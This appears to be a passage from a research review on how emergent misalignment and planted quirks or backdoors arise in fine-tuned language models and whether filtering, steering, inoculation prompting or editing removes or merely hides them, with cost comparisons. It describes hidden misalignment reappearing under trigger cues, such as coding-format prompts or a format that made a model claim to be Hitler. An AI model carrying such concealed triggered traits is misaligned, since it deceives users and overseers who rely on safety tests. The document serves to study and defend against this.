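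The results varied widely with the training method, the quirk and how the researchers generated the data. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to find, but quirks mixed into the original DPO data were often among the hardest. The researchers also trained 96 more models on answers from models that already had a quirk, using a different base model to avoid subliminal learning. These second-generation quirks were generally much harder to identify from the activations than the earlier ones, even though the models expressed them about as often.

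Success at finding one planted trait is therefore weak evidence that a method would find an accidental one. This applies to STIFLE's animal preferences and to the backdoor that amplification exposed. The OLMo 2 results are more convincing because the model's compliance with harmful requests arose in ordinary training, but the researchers already knew what they hoped to find. Szablewski and colleagues used small models and harmless quirks, so the size of the problem in larger models is unknown. The quirks still appeared whenever a prompt raised the right subject, so testing a model's behaviour on a wide range of subjects can catch traits that are hard to detect from its activations.

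## Whether each method removes the cause or hides the symptom

A trait that no longer shows up in tests may be gone, or it may appear only in situations the tests leave out. Telling which is easier when the cause is clear, and three things could count as the cause. The first is the training examples that taught the trait. The second is a disposition from pretraining that made the trait easy to learn, such as an ability to write like a villain. The third is the change in the weights that connects the examples to this disposition, so that the assistant itself now answers like the villain.

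Filtering removes examples from the training data. Training-time methods keep the examples but alter how they change the model's weights. Post-hoc editing counteracts that weight change after training. None of these methods removes the model's underlying disposition toward the unwanted trait, which it probably also needs to understand fiction.

Supporters of filtering argue that it addresses the cause more fully than editing does, because without the examples the weight change never happens and there is nothing to suppress. Critics reply that the disposition remains and other data can bring it out. For example, removing bad medical advice from one dataset does nothing about bad financial advice in the next. Both sides assume that the examples turn the disposition into behaviour, which experiments only partly support.

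### The same examples can have different effects

The training examples alone do not determine how strong a trait becomes. In the clearest case, Drake and Eberstadt found that Qwen2.5-32B, after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The original runs used different learning rates for the two methods, but the gap remained when both used the same rate and training software (3.5% and 0.1%).

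The misalignment rate also depended on the size of the LoRA matrices, falling steadily from 10.4% at rank 1, the smallest, to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a large update can learn insecure coding as a separate skill, but a small one lacks the capacity. In their account, training a small update instead strengthens the existing misaligned persona, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely.

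The weights partly support this explanation. After LoRA training on insecure code, the weight change along the model's misalignment direction was 3.7 times as large as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times after full fine-tuning. But the LoRA weight change was not similarly large along a persona vector built from different questions, so this evidence depends on which direction is used.

The difference between training methods is also far from universal. One of five LoRA runs produced almost no misalignment, and smaller Qwen models produced little at any rank. Training on bad medical advice misaligned the 32B model under both methods, at 25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. So the training method can determine whether a dataset causes broad misalignment, but for some datasets it makes little difference.

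The length of training can also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases the models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success separating misalignment from learning the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and no run was noticeably better aligned than another that fitted the data equally well. Misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. Early stopping may therefore work partly by teaching the model less, and how much less probably depends on the model and the task.

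### What the model already had

The disposition can produce bad behaviour without the harmful training examples. Vetter and colleagues steered an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B with a single sparse autoencoder feature that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or uncensored. Steering made up to 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

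Vetter and colleagues found web documents that activate this feature and trained Gemma 3 on 1,000 synthetic questions and answers based on them. Up to 10.4% of the model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 4.0% at the same learning rate when the training questions and answers were based on random documents. Training on lightly edited versions of the human-written documents made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and at that point about a third of the answers were incoherent.

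One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. The training examples would then mainly select a persona the model already has. If so, filtering out those examples leaves the persona in the model, as the reply to the argument for filtering suggests. But the search through web documents doesn't establish where the personas came from. These models' pretraining data isn't public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute, and a document can activate a feature without having helped create it.

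Human-written text can cause emergent misalignment in other settings. Zhang and colleagues paired chemistry questions from StackOverflow data with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Both were already in question-and-answer format, so the format may matter more than whether a model wrote the text. A filter would have little reason to drop the upvoted answers, even though they also caused misalignment.

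Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the outcome the starting model determines. They used its activations on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, and the predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. The pattern of scores across questions also depended on the harmful dataset, so the starting model does not determine the whole outcome.

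### When there are no bad examples to remove

Some misalignment comes from data in which every example is good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on four small models. The researchers trained the models on advice that was right in its own setting, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data, then asked them about settings where the same advice would be wrong, such as an app that holds its users' personal data. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4%, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2%. In a similar experiment, training on examples of sex-based selection in animal breeding raised misaligned answers about gender equality from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

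A judge had already removed the few training examples it considered misaligned, generally under 1%. Adding general safety data didn't reliably help with the privacy problem, even when there was four times as much of it as training data, but adding good answers about users' privacy did. The misalignment stayed mostly within the subject of the training data, so training probably didn't activate a villainous persona. The models had learned a sensible habit but not its limits, so the dataset needed examples added rather than removed.

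Filtering can also fail because the harmful signal isn't in the text. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides how training changes the probability of each token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested filtering in this setup with misaligned teachers. A judge removed misaligned student answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the samples. The Llama student still became misaligned on 39.6% of test answers, compared with 39.3% without the filter, and Qwen and OLMo students gave similar results. The teacher's guidance on harmless answers was enough to pass on the trait.

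### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar contexts

*Conditional misalignment* provides the strongest evidence that a repair can hide a trait. The researchers tested three remedies: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could make a model look well aligned on the usual questions, but misaligned answers came back when the researchers changed the test prompts to resemble the training data.

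In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. These answers included the harmful advice and extreme views typical of emergent misalignment, not just bad code.

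The cue can also be nontechnical. Another version of GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When someone was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when someone was bored on a road trip.

Corrective fine-tuning worked better. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was near zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. Coding cues can raise the rate to about 65% in insecure-code models that haven't been corrected, so the extra training had removed most of the hidden misalignment too. The remaining misalignment could still matter in a product that answers millions of coding questions.

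Inoculation prompting had the least predictable failures. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one asking it to be truth-seeking. In another test, a small set of examples taught GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler when a particular format appeared, which it did 31% of the time without inoculation. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters nearly eliminated the behavior when the prompt was absent, but the rate rose to close to 100% when the prompt was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the behavior. A different inoculation prompt worked much better and failed only under very similar wording.

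These experiments also change the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' early finding that training on insecure code did no broad harm when the user in the data asked for the code for a good reason. GPT-4.1 trained on the same data was misaligned 7.1% of the time when a test question came with a similar educational explanation. The stated reason had confined most of the misalignment to matching contexts but had not fully prevented it.

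Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning in the data each helped in some cases. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on the reasoning as well as the answers reduced misalignment under the original inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger. The developer restores the prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

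### Why the context becomes a trigger

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. If the training data gives bad advice for every prompt about home networks and good advice only on other subjects, the model can predict a bad answer from the subject alone. Adding more good examples about cooking or travel doesn't correct this, because none of them shows a good answer about home networks.

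As a remedy, they copy sentences about the user's situation from random training prompts and attach them to ordinary safety examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with bad security, legal and medical advice. Each range in the table covers all three subjects, and the cue for each subject was one sentence about the user's situation in that subject.

| Training data | Safety data added | Misaligned without a cue | Misaligned with a cue |
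|---|---|---|---|
| All bad advice | None | 34–38% | 63–75% |
| All bad advice | Generic | 1.9–5.6% | 19–58% |
| All bad advice | Half with copied context | 1.2–6.0% | 2.6–12.8% |
| 10% bad advice | None | 1.7–2.4% | 11.5–22.0% |
| 10% bad advice | Generic | 1.0–1.5% | 7.5–18.3% |
| 10% bad advice | Half with copied context | 1.0–1.2% | 2.0–4.1% |

These rates count only coherent answers. About 40% of the cued answers from the unprotected models were incoherent, so leaving them out inflates the 63–75% figure. The generic rows are still a reason for caution about mixing in safety data, which did very well in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of training-time defences, but that comparison didn't include cues of this kind. Mai and Kaczér chose their safety examples at random, so the version that selects the most useful ones might do better.

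Copying the context didn't stop the models from giving bad advice when asked about the training subject. Models trained only on bad advice still gave misaligned answers to between 93% and 99% of these requests. The method limits how far the behaviour spreads but leaves the narrow behaviour in place, so it is more suitable for a developer who wants to keep that behaviour than for one whose data is bad by accident.

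### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Every realistic filter misses some bad examples, which stay mixed with the good data. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 2,000 pieces of bad medical advice, and a filter removes only bad examples but catches just 90% of them. The 200 that remain make up 2.4% of the data. This is well below the 10% that Mai and Kaczér tested, but *Conditional misalignment* reports some misalignment under a coding cue with only 5% insecure code. Nobody has established how small a share is safe.

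The good examples that a filter removes may matter as much as the bad ones it misses. Suppose the same dataset also contains 1,000 good medical answers. If the filter keeps them all and misses 200 bad ones, about 17% of the remaining medical answers are bad, so a medical subject only weakly predicts a bad answer. But if the filter partly responds to the subject and also drops 900 of the good medical answers, 200 of the remaining 300 are bad. That is two thirds, the same proportion as before filtering, so a medical subject predicts a bad answer as well as it did in the original dataset. This could happen in practice because trait directions can easily pick up the subject of the text. Correcting flagged answers instead of deleting them would avoid the problem.

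The evidence is better for removing all the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure answers to the same coding requests showed close to zero misalignment, with or without the educational cue. That experiment replaced every bad answer, whereas a filter that relies on uncertain scores may miss some.

Most filtering experiments don't show whether any misalignment is conditional. Paulo and colleagues, for example, tested their filtered models on general questions. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 is more informative because the researchers measured harmful compliance on prompts containing the kind of formatting instruction that triggered it. After filtering by score, the model gave fewer harmful answers to these prompts, but it still gave some.

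### How misalignment gets around a block

BLOCK-EM's penalty on 20 features suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations and ran tests to distinguish between them.

The penalised features might have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer restrained what it was meant to. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, which is some evidence against this, but good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its meaning.

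Misalignment might have returned only because the layers after the penalty changed during training. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20 of 32, where the penalty applied, and trained again. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on changes to the later layers.

The remaining explanation was that the model had learned to use other features at or before layer 20. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those of another model on the same text. They put the original model's layer-20 activations into the misaligned model as it generated each token. This eliminated the misalignment without making the answers less coherent. Since the later layers produced no misalignment when given the original activations, the harmful signal must have been present by layer 20.

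They then searched the relapsed model for features again and found new ones at layer 20 that could control misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training. BLOCK-EM had therefore constrained the original features, but the data still rewarded misalignment, and training brought it back through other features.

### What later training does to an edited model

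An edit written into the weights faces a similar problem if someone fine-tunes the model again. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested one edit that suppressed refusals and another that shortened answers on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then gave the models ordinary further training that wasn't designed to undo either edit.

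After supervised fine-tuning, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect on average, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. The brevity edit lost 27%, with large differences between models. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the refusal edit lost only 2% and the brevity edit lost nothing on average. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results don't establish that reinforcement learning itself weakens edits less.

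Further training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even when the old behaviour had largely returned. As with BLOCK-EM, the intervention stayed in place and the behaviour came back through a different mechanism, although Glass and colleagues haven't identified it. A developer has to test the behaviour again, because inspecting the weights isn't enough to confirm that an edit still works.

An edit against malice might last longer than the refusal edit, because ordinary training data contains many refusals but little that rewards malice. Sycophancy is a greater worry because preference training can strengthen it without any obviously sycophantic examples, as it did in OLMo 3. A later round of training could therefore undo an edit without anyone spotting the cause in the data.

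### Tests that separate removal from concealment

The quickest test is to repeat the usual questions in contexts that resemble the training data. A developer who has filtered a dataset can use the flagged examples to choose which subjects and formats to try. Someone who has downloaded a model without its data has to guess, and the Hitler experiment suggests that guessing correctly can be hard. The tests should also go beyond chat. *Conditional misalignment* cites work at Anthropic in which safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

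Another test is to fine-tune the model again and see whether the trait returns. The test needs a comparison model that never had the trait, because enough bad data can misalign either one. If the repaired model develops the trait sooner, part of the cause probably remained. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, so a successful correction doesn't make a model resistant to further bad data. It also reports that misalignment and realignment were both very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, so a single relapse test is weak evidence.

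A developer can also search for new directions or features that control the trait, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. The search should include answers to prompts with cues like those in the training data, since a model that behaves well on ordinary questions may give too few bad answers to build a direction from. Because the original model already has directions that can produce misbehaviour, the developer also needs to check whether the repaired model uses the direction more than the original did.

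Few methods have faced more than one of these tests. A dash means that the experiments described here don't provide a result.

| Method | Training-like contexts | Further fine-tuning | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing all the bad answers | Passed with insecure code | – | – |
| Partial filtering | Some harmful behaviour remained in OLMo 2 | – | – |
| Generic good data in the mixture | Failed | – | – |
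| Good data with copied context | Mostly passed | – | – |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Mostly passed, with 0.41% left in GPT-4o | Misalignment could return | – |
| Inoculation prompting | Failed, less badly with reasoning in the data | – | – |
| BLOCK-EM | – | Failed when the original training continued | Found new features |
| Edits written into the weights | – | Mixed for refusal and brevity | – |
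| Preventative steering | – | – | – |

No test is needed to show that steering or ablation at run time leaves the cause in place, because the weights are unchanged and the trait returns when the edit is turned off. The empty row for preventative steering is a more serious gap. It prevented the most misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, but *Conditional misalignment* didn't test it, so nobody knows whether its rates would stay low if the prompt included a single sentence about the training subject.

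## What each method costs

Once a trait direction exists, ranking a large preference dataset with it can cost about $30. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on that dataset costs roughly ten times as much, so filtering is much cheaper for a developer who hasn't trained the model yet. Editing avoids the second training run, but someone still has to find a direction, choose how strongly to apply it and check what else changed.

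Researchers usually measure computing in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). Goodfire priced an hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at $2.50. Dollar conversions here use that rate unless otherwise stated.

### Building the direction

Much of the cost of a persona vector comes from testing it. Zeng and colleagues steered with each vector at five layers and six strengths, including zero, and had a model judge the answers. This sweep took about 13 GPU-hours per trait for gpt-oss-20b, or roughly $32, and 9.6 GPU-hours for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Auditing 53 traits at 13 GPU-hours each would take about 690 GPU-hours, or $1,700.

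They also propose a short screen, which has the model answer 20 to 40 questions without steering and uses the trait score to predict whether a sweep is worthwhile. The screen needs roughly thirty times fewer steered generations per trait than a full sweep. For Qwen3-8B, its label matched the full sweep's on 49 of 53 traits, and nearly all its errors on the two models were recommendations for unnecessary sweeps. But it ruled out sweeps for only 40% of traits in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss, so a developer who sweeps the rest saves only about half the total computation.

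A direction built from observed misbehaviour can cost far more. To find the 150 prompts behind its behaviour vector, Goodfire had two checkpoints each answer 8,000 harmful requests 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without it. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. Goodfire paid $500 to have the same judge rate both answers in 378,000 preference pairs, so at the same price per answer, scoring 3.2 million would cost about $2,100. The scoring probably cost less than that, since many of the answers were short refusals, but this estimate excludes the cost of generating them.

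A smaller search might have been enough. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, worked better than using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Having GPT-4o-mini write extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones, though multiplying them tenfold made the probes worse. These probes only had to recognise a property, so this few examples might not give a direction good enough for editing.

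Developers can also save work by reusing one vector across several models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, reports that vectors from base checkpoints still steer the model after all its later training. One vector might therefore screen the data for every fine-tune of the same base model. A developer who used the vector for editing would still have to test it on each fine-tuned model.

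### Scoring the data

Kowal and colleagues measured how long their scores took to compute for 1,000 examples from their dataset of political opinions. The last column is an extrapolation that assumes time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Score | Measured time per 1,000 examples | Extrapolated time for 378,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 57 seconds | 6 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 15 hours |
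| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 123 hours |

Concept Influence takes about as long as ordinary influence functions (1,161 seconds), since both need a gradient for every training example. Neither timing includes computing the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of time and memory for a large model. Concept Influence also needs a fine-tuned model, so its total compute includes a training run.

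Goodfire's figures for the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs show a similar gap. Ranking the pairs took about 12 H100-hours ($30) with the direction and 128 ($320) with the gradient method, while the language model judge cost $500 in fees. Each pair has two answers, so doubling the six hours extrapolated for the raw projection also gives 12. The match may be partly luck, because the models and texts were different.

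The $30 doesn't include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. The gradient method has the same extra cost because it used the same prompts, but the judge doesn't need them. The judge could therefore be the cheapest of the three for a developer who will rank one dataset once. The direction becomes cheaper when the developer already has it or can use it many times.

### Retraining

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, a 2026 study of how to choose DPO settings, reports the measured compute for training on a dataset of 258,622 pairs. Nine runs with Llama-3.1-8B took 771 H100-hours, or about 86 each, and 15 runs with Qwen3-8B took 1,578, or about 105 each. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similar figure for an 8B model, 10 hours on eight H100s (80 H100-hours). Its 70B model took 19 hours on 64 H100s (1,216 H100-hours).

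Scaled up to 378,000 pairs, one 8B run would take about 125 to 154 H100-hours, or $310 to $385. If the developer has already trained the model, filtering means paying for this run again, which costs far more than the $30 for scoring. If the developer filters before the first run, scoring is the main extra expense, because they have to pay for training either way. However, they can't use Concept Influence or Goodfire's behaviour vector at that point, because both need a trained model.

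The comparison also depends on the scoring method. Goodfire's gradient method took about as much compute as a training run, so even after the first run, scoring adds little compute only with the less demanding methods.

Retraining on filtered data may take more than one run. The study of DPO settings found that the best learning rate could change with the dataset, and it recommends a small new search for each one. That study tested a completely different dataset, so removing a few percent of the examples with a filter may require less retuning. Settings can be compared after 20 to 30% of a run, which reduces the compute needed for a search.

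Removing bad examples costs much more when they are in an early stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training a 32B reasoning model in several stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at their rate of $2 per GPU-hour. A developer who removed examples from that stage would also have to repeat the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed. Together, these stages took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost up to $440,000.

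Retraining can take less compute than testing a steering direction. In *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning took between 0.67 and 1.5 GPU-hours per dataset, compared with 13 for one steering sweep. For a job this small, a developer who suspects a group of examples can drop them, retrain and check the result. Reinforcement learning in the same project took 92 to 108 GPU-hours per dataset.

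### Editing the model and running it

Setting up an edit usually takes little compute. *FineSteer* (2026) compares four methods that learn how or when to steer Llama 3 8B. Three took 70 to 156 seconds to train. The fourth, which learns its vector with a process similar to DPO, took 8,951 seconds, or about two and a half hours.

The developer then has to choose a steering strength. Testing strengths on a finished model only requires generating and judging more answers, but preventative steering needs a new fine-tune for each strength. Tang and colleagues tried 13 strengths, including zero, for each model and trait. Fine-tuning at 13 strengths would take as much compute as one steering sweep if each LoRA run took about an hour. If each run took 86 GPU-hours, the total would be more than 1,100 GPU-hours, so a developer would want to choose the strength using a small sample of the data.

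Run-time steering adds almost no time or memory to generating each answer. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.88 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.3-70B without steering, and steering changed this by no more than measurement noise. Memory use rose by 0.3 GB, from 141.7 GB. They generated one answer at a time, so the overhead could differ on a server that handles many requests together. More elaborate steering methods can be slower. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that one method, which uses a second network to compute the vector, more than tripled the time needed to process a prompt. An edit written into the weights adds no time or memory when the model runs.

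### Checking for side effects

Both a retrained model and an edited one need testing, which can take as much compute as the repair. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a project on code completion, testing one model on one benchmark took about eight minutes on eight H100s, or roughly one GPU-hour. Over the whole project, training took about 640 H100-hours and evaluation about 500. In the study of DPO settings, evaluation took a smaller share of the compute, about 29%. After a LoRA fine-tune that took one GPU-hour, running ten such benchmarks would take about ten times as much compute as the training.

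Running fewer tests is risky because safety tests can give conflicting results. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B complied with more harmful requests on HarmBench (11.9%, up from 8.2%) but fewer unsafe ones on XSTest (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). The safety results also conflicted for both Qwen models. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed.

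### Losing good data or losing ability

A filter also costs the developer some good data. Suppose 1% of 378,000 examples are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Examples | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3,780 | 3,402 | 378 |
| Harmless | 374,220 | 18,711 | 355,509 |
| Total | 378,000 | 22,113 | 355,887 |

Only 15% of the flagged examples are harmful, because harmless examples are much more common. A second check on the flagged examples could allow many of the harmless ones to be kept. At Goodfire's price, having a language model judge rate all 22,113 would cost about $29. The second check would help only with traits a judge can recognise in the text, and any harmful example the judge wrongly cleared would go back into the training data.

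Losing 5% of the good data may do little damage if the losses are spread evenly. Goodfire dropped 30,000 pairs, more than in this example, without a noticeable fall in mathematics or instruction-following scores, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests. But false positives can cluster. If most of the 18,711 false positives came from the same 20,000 medical answers, the model could lose most of its medical training data while the dataset as a whole looked almost intact.

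A poorly targeted edit can do far more damage. *FineSteer* tested steering meant to make Qwen2.5-7B resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the steering was always on, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 97% to 34%. When a gate turned it on only for prompts resembling jailbreaks, accuracy was 95%. This is probably an extreme case, because steering towards refusal can make a model reject ordinary questions, whereas suppressing a trait such as sycophancy needn't have that effect.

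A wrongly dropped example is one of hundreds of thousands, and the model may learn the same thing from others. If the gate on a run-time edit wrongly activates on 5% of ordinary prompts, the edit alters the answers to those prompts every time. But a developer can switch off a faulty run-time edit at once, while restoring wrongly dropped data requires another round of training.

### Who can use which method

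Often the choice depends less on price than on access to the data, the weights and the training process.

| Position | Filter and retrain | Change the training | Edit activations or weights | Corrective fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with all the data and checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning provider | Yes, if the customer agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's customer, without access to the weights | Yes, with scores based on the text | Only through the data, as with inoculation prompts | No | Yes |
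| User with only the weights | No | No | Yes | Yes, with new examples |

A fine-tuning provider has the strongest reason to build directions in advance, because many customers start from the same model. Based on Kowal and colleagues' timings, a dataset of 6,000 examples would take about six minutes with the raw projection, 14 minutes with the projection difference and two hours with Concept Influence. The first two are fast enough to run on every job. Concept Influence could take longer than a small fine-tune, so it makes more sense for jobs that have already produced a bad model.

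A provider's customers usually can't read the activations of a proprietary model. They could score the data with an open model instead, but the most harmful examples for one model aren't always the most harmful for another. A language model judge doesn't need activations, but it costs more per example.

For users of open models, the choice depends on what the developer released. Many companies publish only the final weights, which are enough for editing but not for filtering. Ettinger and colleagues released the data and checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3, so an outsider can remove examples and retrain from the checkpoint just before the stage that used them. The outsider would still have to pay for the computing, which could be too expensive for the 32B model.
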